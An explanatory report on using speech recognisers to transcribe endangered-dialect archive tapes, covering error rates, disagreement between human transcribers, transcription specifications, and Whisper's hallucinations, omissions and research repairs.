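# Speech recognition errors in archive transcripts of endangered dialects, and how to check them

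## How speech recognisers write down a dialect, and why archives use them

Archives of endangered languages hold many hours of speech that few living people could write down, and some have begun to transcribe it with speech recognisers, models that turn recorded speech into text. The recordings of Louisiana Creole that the linguist Lorenzo Dow Turner made in New Orleans in 1935 are typical of these holdings. Louisiana Creole is a French-based language that arose on the plantations. Turner recorded its speakers in the waiting rooms of Black doctors, which had electricity and which the speakers trusted, but he never got to analyse the recordings. Oliver Mayeux, a linguist at the University of Cambridge, has now analysed them. Nautilus' *Listen to the Earliest Known Recordings of a Nearly Dead American Language* (2026) describes them as the earliest known recordings of the language.

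Mayeux found far more variety in the recordings than in the written texts on which linguists had relied. Creole fuses the French article with its noun, so *lapolis* is a single word for "policemen". A transcriber who knew only French might write *la police* and lose that piece of grammar. The work needed someone who knows Creole, and few people do. The University of Cambridge's *Dr Oliver Mayeux* puts the number of speakers at 3,500 to 6,000, most of them elderly, while Nautilus gives fewer than 10,000.

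A language is endangered when its speakers are few or ageing and children have largely stopped learning it, so each year fewer people can check a transcript. In this report, "dialect" means any spoken variety without a widely used written standard of its own, including varieties that linguists class as separate languages, such as Louisiana Creole. The standard language is the written, taught variety closest to the dialect (French, in the case of Creole), and developers train recognisers mostly on it. Much of the research concerns dialects that are not endangered, partly because they have enough transcribed speech for an experiment.

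### The backlog

Most recordings have no one like Mayeux to work on them. The Pacific and Regional Archive for Digital Sources in Endangered Cultures (PARADISEC), run by three Australian universities, has digitised field tapes since 2003. *PARADISEC*, an entry by DELAMAN, the network of such archives, lists 471,693 files in 2026, with more than 19,000 hours of audio in more than 1,400 languages. *Easper* (Mahmudi, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives over 21,000 hours, which may include the soundtracks of the archive's videos. Transcripts are much scarcer. Thieberger's 2025 talk, *The Pacific and Regional Archive for Digital Sources in Endangered Cultures (PARADISEC)*, lists 14,000 transcript files, 17,900 hours of audio and 3,500 hours of video. A transcript file can cover two minutes or two hours, so these figures don't show what percentage of the recordings has been transcribed, but the archive's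 own staff say a large part of the collection remains unheard.

PARADISEC's *Online media annotation* (2026) explains that for many of the tapes, the only written information is a few notes on the cover. One person would need more than ten working years to play all the audio once, and the archive has a small staff and no core funding. Volunteers have helped by writing summaries. The summary of a 40-minute tape from Vanuatu has seven lines, including a reading of the prodigal son in Omba and "story text". Someone could use it to find the story, but not to learn what the storyteller said. A full transcript, even a rough one, would give the archive what PARADISEC's *Large language models for small languages* calls "a searchable index of the recordings".

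Transcripts are scarce because they are slow to make. Linguists call this the "transcription bottleneck", a term for which *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages* (2026) cites a 2018 article by Seifart and colleagues. A professional needs three to six hours to transcribe an hour of English. Field recordings take up to 40 hours per hour of audio, according to a survey of 51 linguists cited in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026). Liang's dissertation on recognisers for endangered languages, *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition* (2026), gives up to 50 hours for a newly documented language. At the upper figure of 40 hours, transcribing PARADISEC's audio would take one person over four hundred working years.

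The transcriber has to tell the speakers apart, mark where each utterance starts and stops, and spell words consistently. Where no standard spelling exists, each doubtful word also requires a decision about how to write the language, and only a handful of people may have the training to make it.

A recogniser can transcribe a recording quickly. PARADISEC's *Speech recognition on your laptop* (2026) describes a desktop program, Easper, that divided a 44-minute recording into segments in under three minutes and transcribed it in seven. But the output "always needs checking and correcting", and that takes most of the time. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) measured the time correction takes for Bambara, a language of Mali that is not endangered but that few people read or write. Ten transcribers with native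 proficiency corrected machine drafts of about 53 hours of speech. They needed some 36 hours of labour per hour of audio when they worked at home, and about 30 when three of them worked under observation for a day. Even with a machine draft, the transcribers had trouble with small dialect differences and with fitting sounds to a script they seldom used in daily life.

An earlier Bambara project took about 60 hours of work per hour of recording, and Diarra and colleagues don't mention any machine draft in that project. The drafts may therefore have halved the work, but the projects used different software and annotators, and firm measurements of the saving are rare for any small language. It seems clear that a draft takes minutes to produce while a corrected transcript takes days, so an archive with thousands of hours of tape and no transcribers will be tempted to stop at the draft.

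### From sound to text

How reliable a draft is depends partly on how the recogniser makes it. A digital recording is a long list of numbers, usually 16,000 for each second of sound by the time it reaches a recogniser. Software cuts the recording into segments several seconds long, at silences or changes of speaker. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a family of recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, built in both of the main designs, so it is a convenient guide to how recognisers work.

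The first part of the model turns sound into feature vectors, lists of numbers that each summarise a 25-millisecond slice of the recording. A new slice starts every 20 milliseconds, so a second of speech becomes about fifty vectors.

The next part is the encoder, a much larger network that recomputes each vector using the ones around it. It uses them because sounds change with their neighbours. In quick speech, the *n* of "ten boys" is often closer to an *m*, and the encoder's output for that slice can take account of the *b* that follows. Most of the encoder's training uses no text. The training software masks stretches of a recording, and the network has to pick the vector that belongs in the gap from among a hundred wrong ones taken from the same utterance. Omnilingual ASR's encoder was trained this way on 4.3 million hours of speech.

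Text enters at the last stage, where the two designs differ. A CTC model (the letters stand for connectionist temporal classification) adds a single layer on top of the encoder. For every slice, that layer gives a probability to each character in its inventory and to a "blank", which means that no new character starts here. To read off the text, the software merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. Many different labellings of the slices collapse to the same text, so the probability of a text *y* for a sound *x* is a sum over all of them:

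P(y | x) = Σ over labellings a that collapse to y of Π over slices t of p(aₜ | x)

The characters already written appear nowhere on the right-hand side. Each label depends on the sound alone.

The other design replaces the single layer with a text-generating decoder, a network of the same type as the one inside a chatbot. It produces the transcript piece by piece, and each piece depends on the sound and on all the text so far:

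P(y | x) = Π over pieces i of p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x)

Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, works like this, and so does the larger variant of Omnilingual ASR. The transcript ends when the decoder produces an end marker. The formula does not tie the length of the text to the length of the sound, which is one reason such a model can output a sentence where the recording is silent or stop before the speaker does.

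An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that in some dialect of English a *lannert* is a fishing net, that the word is in neither model's training data, and that a woman on a tape says:

*she hung the lannert by the door*

The CTC model labels the slices of the unknown word one by one, perhaps as l l – a a – n n n – e r – t, with dashes for blanks. Merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks leaves *lanert*. The spelling is wrong because a double letter survives only if there is a blank between the two copies, but the transcript still records the word's sounds.

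The decoder has produced "she hung the lan" and needs a continuation. Suppose the sound fits *-nert* twenty times better than *-tern*. In the English text the decoder learned from, though, "lantern" might be a thousand times likelier in that position than anything beginning "lannert". Combining the two makes *lantern* fifty times likelier. A real decoder learns a single probability from sound and text together instead of storing separate factors, but the effect is similar. The transcript now has a woman hanging up a lantern by a door, which is plausible.

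A CTC model also picks up some habits of its training languages, because its encoder takes in the surrounding sound and the final stage of training fits it to written text. The effect is weaker, though, and the failures tend to look different. *Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets* (2025) reports an example from Akan, a major language of Ghana. Whisper transcribed the biblical name Nebukadnezar as "Neburankan", while Wav2Vec2, a CTC model, transcribed it as "NebukaX". The CTC output is obviously broken, whereas "Neburankan" looks like a name and could easily go unnoticed. The paper concludes that visibly broken output gives a human corrector the clearer signal.

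This example is a single word, and the advantage depends on the reader. *Lanert* stands out because the words around it are ordinary English. To a reader who does not know the language of a transcript, every word is as unfamiliar as *lanert*, so a CTC model's misspellings are no easier to spot than Whisper's inventions.

### Counting the errors

Researchers usually report the quality of a recogniser as a word error rate. They compare its output with a reference transcript, that is, one made by a person, and count the words that the machine substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). N is the number of words in the reference transcript:

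word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The character error rate is calculated the same way, but with characters instead of words. The reference transcript in the example has 7 words, or 32 characters including spaces. Both machine versions get one word wrong, so both have a word error rate of 1/7, or 14.3%. *Lanert* is missing one letter, so that version has a character error rate of 1/32, or 3.1%. *Lantern* differs from *lannert* in two letters, so the rate for that version is 2/32, or 6.3%. Either type of error rate can exceed 100% if the machine inserts enough text.

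People who work with field recordings tend to prefer the character error rate to the word error rate. Mahmudi and colleagues point out that the word error rate heavily penalises languages whose spelling is not fixed, while the character error rate approximates how many keystrokes a corrector will need. Liang adds that counting words requires stable spelling and agreement about where words begin and end. PARADISEC's program has a character error rate of about 10% for Nafsan, a language of Vanuatu, or roughly one correction for every ten characters.

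Neither rate measures how much an error changes the meaning. The scores of the transcript with the lantern and the one with the misspelt net differ by only one letter. A rate found with one recogniser also does not carry over to another. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared recognisers on English recordings. The same speakers, aged 46 to 65, had the highest error rate of any age group with Whisper's medium-sized model (11.8% of words) and the lowest with a model from the Qwen3 family (2.8%).

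A more basic problem for archives is that both formulas divide by the length of a reference transcript, and the tapes that most need a recogniser are the ones nobody has transcribed.

### A transcript that reads well

Three kinds of failure matter most for dialect recordings. A hallucination is fluent text that corresponds to nothing in the recording, such as "and then she walked home" where the tape holds only wind. An omission is speech, such as "by the door", that is missing from the transcript with nothing to mark the gap. Normalisation replaces the dialect's words, sounds or grammar with those of the standard language, as when *lannert* becomes *lantern* or *lapolis* becomes *la police*. Normalisation is common. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) found that Whisper's output for dialect speech was nearly always closer to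 Standard German than to the dialect.

All three can produce a transcript that looks clean. A human transcriber who is unsure will often leave a gap or a question mark, but a recogniser's plain text has no such marks unless someone sets it up to include them. An archivist who is responsible for the transcript but doesn't know the language therefore sees sentences that read well and cannot tell whether they are right. PARADISEC's new annotation tool sends each transcript to a workspace for approval before the archive accepts it, but this helps only as far as the approver can understand the recording.

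PARADISEC relied on that kind of knowledge when it judged its Nafsan transcripts to be good. The recogniser was trained on transcripts that Thieberger had made, so someone at the archive could read its output and find the errors. In its post, PARADISEC says it plans to use the same model for the neighbouring languages Lelepa and Ngunese, and later to build one for the many recordings in similar languages that have virtually no description. With each of those steps, the archive is less likely to have someone who would notice the word for "lantern" in place of the word for "net".

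## Deciding what the transcript must preserve

An archive has to decide what a transcript is for before anyone can count its errors. A transcriber who hears *lannert* and writes "fishing net" has made a mistake if the transcript is for linguists, who want the dialect word. If it is for museum visitors who don't know the word, "fishing net" is better. Fidelity here means how far a transcript keeps what the speaker said, in the form they said it, judged against the transcript's purpose.

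Guides for transcribers give opposite instructions. Columbia Center for Oral History Research's *Oral History Transcription Style Guide* (2022) puts the speaker's intended meaning ahead of fidelity to the recording. It tells transcribers to change "gotta" to "got to" and to leave out "um" and most false starts that the speaker goes on to correct. Ohio Memory's *Guide to Transcribing and Summarizing Oral Histories* (2021) tells transcribers to write "gotta" and keep the false starts. Both approaches are reasonable, but a transcript that follows one guide will have many errors when checked against the other.

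### Five kinds of transcript

Suppose that the woman with the net repeats a word, hesitates and drops an *h*. An archive could put any of these on file:

| Kind | Example | Hesitations and repetitions | Words from another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonetic transcript | ʃi ʃi ʊŋ ðə əm lanət baɪ ðə dɔː | Keeps them as sounds | Writes them as the speaker pronounced them |
| Dialect spelling | she, she hung the, um, lannert by the door | Keeps or drops them, by rule | Keeps them, ideally with a tag |
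| Standard-language rendering | She hung the fishing net by the door. | Usually drops them | Translates them, or adds a translation |
| Search index | lannert, 14:32 | Ignores them | May cover only one of the languages |
| Summary | A woman describes where her family kept its fishing gear. | Ignores them | Notes at most that the speaker switches |

Linguists who study pronunciation need the phonetic transcript, the only one of the five that shows the missing *h*, but few other people can read it. More detail also gives transcribers more to disagree about. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which transcribers agreed more on phonetic transcripts that made fewer distinctions.

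Dialect spelling suits learners, dictionary makers and most linguists. It keeps words such as *lannert* and *lapolis* but loses finer detail of pronunciation. But someone has to choose the spelling, and speakers may not welcome that. *Saar-Voice* (2026), which describes a corpus of the Saarbrücken dialect of German, cites a survey in which 65% of participating dialect speakers opposed a standardised spelling. A spelling that an archive publishes can become the one learners copy. In *Meeting the transcription challenge*, Himmelmann (2018) argues that transcribing an undocumented language involves "language making".

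An archive can also keep two versions of a transcript. Ko and Burch (2025), in *Transcription as an iterative and interpretive practice*, did this for Crow, an endangered language of Montana. Their version for learners follows the standard spelling, while the one for researchers and advanced learners keeps false starts and the forms of fast speech. Where a speaker said that there were only two television stations, the learners' version has *dúupkaatiik* and the researchers' version has *lúupkaatiik*, because in fast speech a *d* can become an *l* after a vowel.

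A standard-language rendering serves historians and the general public, but it loses the dialect's words and grammar, and often some of the speaker's manner. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found that Whisper's Standard German output mostly dropped conjunctions and small particles such as *halt*, which add little to the facts but show how the speaker is presenting them. Some recognisers may produce only a standard-language rendering. The *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "translation-based approach" to dialects without writing conventions. Writing both a dialect transcript and a standard-language version by hand need not be slow for someone fluent in both varieties. The annotator for *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*, a native speaker of a Bavarian dialect, needed five to eight minutes per minute of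 dialect speech.

A transcript that serves as a search index helps people find a passage and then listen to it. *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora* (San, Bartelds and colleagues, 2022) describes one built for 136 hours of tape that Jimmie Barker, the last first-language speaker of the Aboriginal language Muruwari, recorded in the early 1970s. Barker discusses Muruwari words in English. The software separates the two languages and transcribes only the English, so a comment such as "this word means soft" shows where to find the Muruwari word. The transcripts leave the Muruwari blank because its spelling is still being developed. Barker's grandson, who decides who may hear the tapes, had worked through about 40 hours in four years and can now scan the rough English text first.

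Other projects search for a list of known words in the endangered language itself, as in *Spoken Term Detection Methods for Sparse Transcription in Very Low-resource Settings* (2021). An index can tolerate many errors, but some matter more than others. *What shall we do with an hour of data?* (2021) separates precision (how many of the hits contain the word) from recall (how many of the word's occurrences the search finds). Low precision wastes a listener's time, but low recall seems worse for an archive, because someone who gets no hits may conclude that nobody on the tapes used the word.

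A summary keeps none of the wording, but it is enough for a person deciding whether to request a tape.

An archive that doesn't choose will still get one of these kinds, because a recogniser learns the style of the transcripts in its training data. The National Library of Norway's *NB-Whisper Large* has separate versions for different styles. The default writes grammatical sentences, a "verbatim" version is for linguistic analysis, and a "semantic" one is for minutes and subtitles. Other recognisers don't have their style labelled. *Swedish Whispers* (2025) describes a recogniser trained partly on television subtitles, which condense speech so that viewers have time to read. Dutch subtitles also replace colloquial words. In an example from *Leveraging Broadcast Media Subtitle Transcripts for Automatic Speech Recognition and Subtitling* (2025), the speaker's *ge* ("you") becomes *je*.

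### How far people disagree

Competent transcribers write down different things even when the kind of transcript is settled. Heuser and colleagues collected four professional transcripts of the same ten hours of African American English, one by linguists and three from commercial services. Any two transcripts differed by roughly 10% to 20% of words. Of the causes the researchers tested, the largest was the treatment of fillers, restarts and repetitions, followed by dialect grammar. One company's guide told its transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", but these two aims can conflict when a dialect's grammar differs from the standard.

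The figure can be much lower. *PAREDA* (2026) reports a 2.77% difference between two people's corrected transcripts of English research discussions. But English spelling is standardized, software had made the formatting consistent, and both people started from the same machine draft.

Transcribers can also disagree when a language has a written standard. *Variation in native speaker transcription* describes eight linguistics students, all native or near-native speakers of Catalan, who transcribed the same short story. Some wrote *la oportunitat* ("the opportunity") and others *l'oportunitat*. They differed on the boundary between article and noun, which also matters in Louisiana Creole, and a grammarian working from the transcripts would get different data from each student.

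Ko and Burch found that one listener can also hear the same passage differently on different days. Felice Big Day, a Crow speaker who helped them interpret recordings, heard the pronoun *ko* in one passage, then heard it as *kon* five days later. On another tape, Charles Yarlott, from a different town, used the word *ammaaítchiluua* for "store". Big Day repeated it as *ammaaíaschiluua*, the form in the dictionary. An acoustic analysis favoured Yarlott's form, and he confirmed it when they asked him. Without him, a human listener's substitution would have caused the archive to lose a variant that no dictionary records.

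Transcribers may make similar repairs when speakers mix languages. Ko and Burch cite the case of a native speaker of Bukiyip, in Papua New Guinea, who removed the repetitions from recordings and translated the speakers' Tok Pisin words back into Bukiyip.

### One Ikema utterance, written three ways

*Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages* gives the fullest comparison of people and machine on an endangered language. Its subject is Ikema Miyakoan, a language of the Miyako Islands in southern Japan with about 1,300 speakers, most of them over 60. The researchers assembled 6.33 hours of transcribed speech from fieldwork, dictionary entries and audiobooks, much of it spoken by one man, and used 80% of it to train CTC models. The best model had a character error rate of 14.8%.

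That model wrote Ikema in Roman letters. A matching model for kana, the Japanese syllabic characters that the community uses more, had a character error rate of 20.94%. The gap may be partly because a wrong vowel makes a whole kana character wrong but only one Roman letter. The kana model had a slightly lower word error rate, at 62.56% against 64.99%.

Two annotators then transcribed 3 minutes 38 seconds of new speech in kana. Annotator A had worked on Ikema for 19 years and annotator B for less than one, and neither is a native speaker. Each corrected a machine draft for one half and transcribed the other from scratch, with the halves swapped between them. The draft cut A's time from 11:36 to 9:43 and B's from 30:49 to 25:00. The study reports these as speedups of 19% and 23%, which are time savings of 16% and 19%. These figures are only a first indication because they come from two people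 and under four minutes of speech, but experience clearly mattered far more than the draft.

The finished transcripts differed from each other by 17.32% of characters and 46.24% of words. One example is an utterance meaning roughly "if they come here and get together, well". The error rates below use B's version as the reference and count the Roman letters and spaces.

| Version | Text | Word error rate | Character error rate |
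|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | umatti ugunaaitigaa Nmeera | 80% | 10.7% |
| Annotator B | uma tti ugunaaitigaa Nme ira | reference | reference |
| Recogniser | uma tiugunaitaaNmyara | 80% | 32.1% |

A wrote *umatti* ("coming here") as one word because speakers run it together, while B divided it into its parts. They differed in the same way on the filler *Nmeera*. Only one of B's five words appears in A's version, so it needs four edits to match B's and has a word error rate of 80%. The recogniser's output also shares only one word with B's and has the same error rate, even though A is a specialist with 19 years' experience.

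The character error rate does separate them, and it makes the recogniser look three times worse than A. Yet the recogniser's transcript is in some ways the closest to the sound. Both annotators wrote the suffix *-tigaa* in full, but speakers often shorten it to *-taa*, which is what the recogniser wrote. It also wrote *Nmya* and *ra*, which are known pronunciations of *Nme* and *ira*. The study attributes this closeness to the recogniser's CTC design. The missing spaces are errors, and the single *t* and short *a* where both annotators wrote long ones may be too. Someone who wanted a phonetic record might still prefer the recogniser's transcript, but a learner could hardly use it.

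### When a correct hearing counts as an error

The same thing happened with Yan-nhangu, a dormant Aboriginal language of northern Australia. For *Linguistically Informed Tokenization Improves ASR for Underresourced Languages* (2025), Daul, Tosolini and Bowern trained CTC models on up to 156 minutes of speech, excluding every segment that contained English. One model used the ordinary spelling, in which two letters such as *nh* can stand for a single sound, and the other used one symbol per sound. The model with one symbol per sound made 1,434 errors on the evaluation recordings, compared with 1,654 for the ordinary spelling. This exaggerates the difference, because a mistake over one sound can count as two wrong letters in the ordinary spelling, but the word error rate generally improved as well.

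Bowern, who had made the original transcripts, then corrected four minutes of output and sorted the errors. Some were plain mistakes, such as wrong letters. In others, the recogniser had transcribed the sounds correctly but broken a spelling rule. Twice, for example, a speaker pronounced a syllable as a nasal consonant with no vowel, and the recogniser left out the vowel that the spelling requires. In three more places, Bowern could not decide between the recogniser's word and the one in the original transcript, even though native speakers had discussed those transcripts when they were new. Correction took 20 minutes, or five minutes for each minute of speech. Bowern estimated that transcribing without a draft would take 15 minutes for each minute of speech.

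*Connecting Automated Speech Recognition to Transcription Practices* (Billings, McDonnell and colleagues, 2025) describes adding speech recognition to an existing workflow for Nasal, an endangered language of Sumatra with about 3,000 speakers. Two of those speakers had been transcribing it for years in four steps: dividing the recording into short units, writing down the Nasal, adding discourse marks and an Indonesian translation, and noting context such as switches of language. The researchers used the recogniser only for the second step, writing down the Nasal, which takes by far the longest.

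On two new excerpts, the recogniser got 60.1% and 54.1% of words wrong, but only 21.4% and 20.4% of characters. Even so, both transcribers worked 11% to 32% faster with its drafts in all four tests. Most corrections were a single letter or word, and the transcribers needed to replay the audio less often. The larger gains came when they had already transcribed the excerpt once, so the smaller gains are the safer estimate.

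Part of the error rate came from the human transcripts. The Nasal word for "just" can be *gauh* or *gawuh*, and the transcribers had used both. They also sometimes wrote *jenu* ("earlier") where the speaker said the short form *nu*, so a recogniser that correctly wrote *nu* would be marked wrong. After the team standardised the vowel spellings, added seven hours of recordings and switched to a larger model, the word error rate was 37.0%. Because the team made all three changes together, the effect of the spelling changes alone is unknown.

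### What an error rate can mean

Disagreement between annotators limits how closely any transcript can match both. If a recogniser had reproduced annotator A's Ikema transcript exactly, it would still have had a character error rate of about 17% against B's. The edits from A's transcript to the machine's plus those from the machine's to B's must at least equal the edits from A's to B's, so the machine's error rate against at least one annotator must be about 8.7% or more.

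The actual Ikema draft differed from A by 29.61% and from B by 25.25%, and the rate fell to 20.34% when the researchers ignored minor spelling ambiguities. The two human transcripts differed from each other by 17.32%, so these figures are much less alarming than they would be if the humans had agreed completely. The true gap may be wider, because each annotator had corrected the draft for half the passage, and reading a draft can influence what a person hears.

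A low word error rate can also mislead, because it may partly reflect a transcription style that the recogniser shares with the human reference. In the study by Heuser and colleagues, the recogniser made by the company Rev had been trained on the work of Rev's own staff, and it produced transcripts most like theirs. Changing the human reference could move a recogniser's word error rate by 5 points. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) isolated this effect by scoring Whisper on English talks against a verbatim reference and a cleaned-up one. The word error rate was 5.7% with one and 7.3% with the other, although Whisper missed the same 3.8% of the content words. On meeting recordings, the two human references differed from each other by 12.1%.

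A character error rate of 15% could come from a recogniser that misidentifies sounds or from one that identifies them well but uses a different spelling. Readers can interpret the rate only if they have a written definition of what counts as an error.

### A specification

For an archive that wants a dialect spelling, a page like this would do:

1. The transcript is in dialect spelling, for learners and linguists. Any standard-language translation goes in a separate field.
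2. Follow the spelling of the named dictionary. The attached word list gives accepted variants, and any of them counts as correct.
3. Write the form that the speaker used, even if a fuller one exists (*nu*, not *jenu*).
4. Write hesitations, false starts and repetitions, and tag them so that software can hide them.
5. Keep words from other languages, tag them with the name of the language, and do not translate them into the dialect.
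6. Mark speech that you cannot make out, with the time. If two readings are plausible, give both.
7. Count wrong word boundaries separately from other errors.
8. Keep every version, with its date and the name of the transcriber or recogniser.
9. Have two people transcribe one passage without a draft, and publish the difference between them next to the recogniser's error rate.

The tags follow the Ikema corpus, which also marks songs, personal names and passages that the annotators could not understand. Ko and Burch advise keeping every version, and admit they had replaced many of their own early drafts before they thought of it. The US National Park Service (2023) suggests that projects also decide how to handle laughter, long pauses and time codes, and give transcribers a list of proper nouns.

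The ninth rule is necessary no matter how careful the other eight are. For *SHAMS* (2026), a set of Levantine Arabic recordings, two native speakers marked vowels under an explicit protocol. The second could see the consonants the first had written. They agreed on 93.2% of the marks, excluding the 142 words (of 1,881) whose consonants didn't match.

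## Passages the recogniser invents or leaves out

Recognisers sometimes add sentences that nobody said and leave out others that the speaker said. A transcription specification doesn't help with either error, because it only covers how to write down what a speaker said.

Most inventions come from recognisers with a text-generating decoder. In the *lannert* example, the decoder's learned predictions outweighed fairly clear sound. Suppose the woman stops talking and the tape holds fifteen seconds of wind. Wind fits every word about equally badly, so the sound x has almost no influence and p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x) comes close to p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁). The decoder then outputs whatever usually comes next in its training text.

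Where there is no speech, Whisper should output an end marker immediately, but its training data were a poor guide to that. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio without checking the captions by hand. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that some of the silence, noise and music may have had unrelated text attached. This would explain why many of the invented passages sound like the end of an online video ("Thank you for watching").

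The decoder can also get stuck repeating a phrase. Once it has written the phrase twice, the text so far makes a third copy more likely, and weak audio does little to break the pattern. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* tested recognisers on English recordings with 30% of the signal blanked out. Whisper's small model added 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops, while the much larger large-v3 added 10,365, 35% of them in loops. For Wav2Vec2, a CTC model, the share was under 2%, and most of what it added was phonetic garble. Loops were also rare (under 4%) for a Qwen3 model that has a text-generating decoder, so this design can produce loops but doesn't always do so.

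*Beyond Transcription* (2025) traced Whisper's repetition loops largely to one of the 640 attention heads in its decoder, small units that select which parts of the sound to use for the next piece of text. Intervening on that head alone suppressed repetition by 78.1% in a test on 102 utterances prone to it.

Recognisers without such a decoder rarely invent fluent text. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 noisy, echoing or accented English clips through a CTC model and a transducer, which includes a small text predictor. They flagged 185 outputs from the CTC model and 116 from the transducer, nearly all because the output shared no run of four words with the reference. Most of these were ordinary errors in short sentences, where one wrong word can be enough to prevent a four-word match. A language model classified only one of the CTC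 model's flagged outputs and eight of the transducer's as fluent inventions. In one of the eight, birds that "still look like a dinosaur" became "her that look like a diamond sword".

Field tapes contain many things that trigger these failures, such as silences while a speaker thinks of a word the linguist has asked for, gaps between stories when the recorder keeps running, singing, generators and animals. In a test reported in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026), Whisper transcribed a rooster as "i'm the best". The speech may also be in a language the recogniser was not trained on, in which case even a clear voice gives the decoder weak evidence. None of the experiments below used field tapes of an endangered language, so they show what can go wrong and how, but not how often it would happen in an archive.

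### Text where nobody is speaking

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large independent count of Whisper's inventions. The team ran 13,140 short segments of English interviews through Whisper in April and May 2023 and looked for passages that changed between runs, because inventions usually did. They checked these by hand and confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Of the 312 transcripts with inventions from the two runs, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up relationship or a false claim of authority. One speaker said that a girl had called her father to get "little Fluffy" down from a tree. Whisper transcribed this correctly but then added "That's my daughter", which a reader of an oral history would have no reason to doubt.

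Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and tends to cause long pauses. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of their segments, compared with 1.2% for the other speakers. Pauses and other non-vocal sound took up 41% of their recordings and 15% of the other speakers' recordings. But within each group, the segments with invented text had only slightly more non-vocal sound than the rest (42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia), so pauses seem to explain only part of the risk.

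When the researchers transcribed the 187 segments again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. However, they had cut the interviews into pieces of about one sentence, which removes much of the silence that a whole tape would contain.

Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested Whisper large-v3 on recordings with no speech. The model produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone (the faint background sound of an empty room), 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, all three figures are 100%.

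To measure how common such failures are in ordinary collections, Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for two signs: the same piece of text six or more times in a row, and words where a voice detector found no speech. The failure rate was 54.70% in AudioSet, whose YouTube clips are not trimmed to the speech, 2.94% in recordings of meetings, and 0.01% in carefully selected read speech. An uncut field tape is probably closer to AudioSet than to read speech. But the search would miss fluent invented text that replaces someone's actual words, so these figures depend heavily on how much of each collection is not speech.

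Developers can train a recogniser to write nothing when there is no speech by adding clips without speech, each paired with an empty transcript. A Malay version of Whisper trained with such clips wrote words on only 16.7% of the room-tone clips and 9.3% of the clips of other sounds. But the training also made it less likely to transcribe real speech. When Zolkepli tested it on recordings of a synthetic voice saying phrases like "thank you for watching", it recovered 41.1% of them, against 68.0% for the model it was based on and 69.8% for large-v3. It also wrote nothing for 58.0% of the clips that consisted of a repeated word or phrase, which is worrying for languages that repeat words as part of their grammar.

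### Repairs inside the model

To reduce inventions, Zolkepli trained models on clips without speech and on clips in which a phrase that Whisper is known to invent is actually spoken. The phrases came from a list of 40,891 in 100 languages. Speech synthesisers read out those that had turned up at least twice, producing 22,845 clips with the phrase as the correct transcript. Zolkepli added these to clips of silence, noise and music with empty transcripts, and trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included the spoken phrases. The models trained with the spoken phrases invented less on real recordings without speech in 31 pairs, and were better at recovering spoken phrases in 32.

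The best model wrote words on one of the 42 room-tone clips (2.4%) and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. On real recordings without speech, chosen because a Whisper model had failed on them, the rate of invented text was still 47.8%, down from 99.9%. Testing the repair only in English would have missed most of the damage, because the word error rate on English audiobooks rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, while the average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. Every model in the experiment did worse than the original on the 58-language measure.

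Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala did no retraining. They changed the decoder's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Using clips without speech, they compared the activations when Whisper had written something with those when it had correctly written nothing, and extracted the few directions B along which the two groups differed most. While the model runs, their software removes the part of each activation h that lies along those directions:

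h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here α sets the strength of the correction, which raises Whisper's estimated probability that a clip contains no speech. A built-in filter then discards the text. A "gated" version applies the correction only if the initial estimate is above a low threshold. It reduced how often Whisper produced text for clips without speech, from 31.31% to 3.74% of those clips, averaged over three sizes of Whisper and three sets of sounds. But the system also discarded real speech in 1.4% to 2.9% of English audiobook clips with large-v3, and in up to 10.0% with the medium model.

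Aparin and colleagues intervened earlier, in the encoder. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands, and shifted the ten features that best predicted invented text. For large-v3, the rate of invented text on sounds without speech fell from 86.88% to 27.33%, but the word error rate on clear English audiobooks rose from 2.1% to 3.7%. On Chinese read aloud, the character error rate rose from 9.29% to 59.92%, probably in part because the autoencoder's training had included no Chinese speech. It would not have included an endangered dialect either, so the same change could make an archive's dialect transcripts less accurate.

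### Speech that goes missing

The quiet Malay model shows the opposite failure, omission. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven recognisers for omission on recordings of 107 people who read the same English passage twice, once normally and once in a whisper. All the systems handled the normal readings well. On the whispered ones, four systems left out 7% to 31% of the words and six left out under 2%. The recogniser Whisper, which the researchers ran themselves, left out about 10%. A whisper is only a rough substitute for the voice of a frail speaker or one who sat too far from the microphone, but the results show that one system can leave out faint speech that another transcribes.

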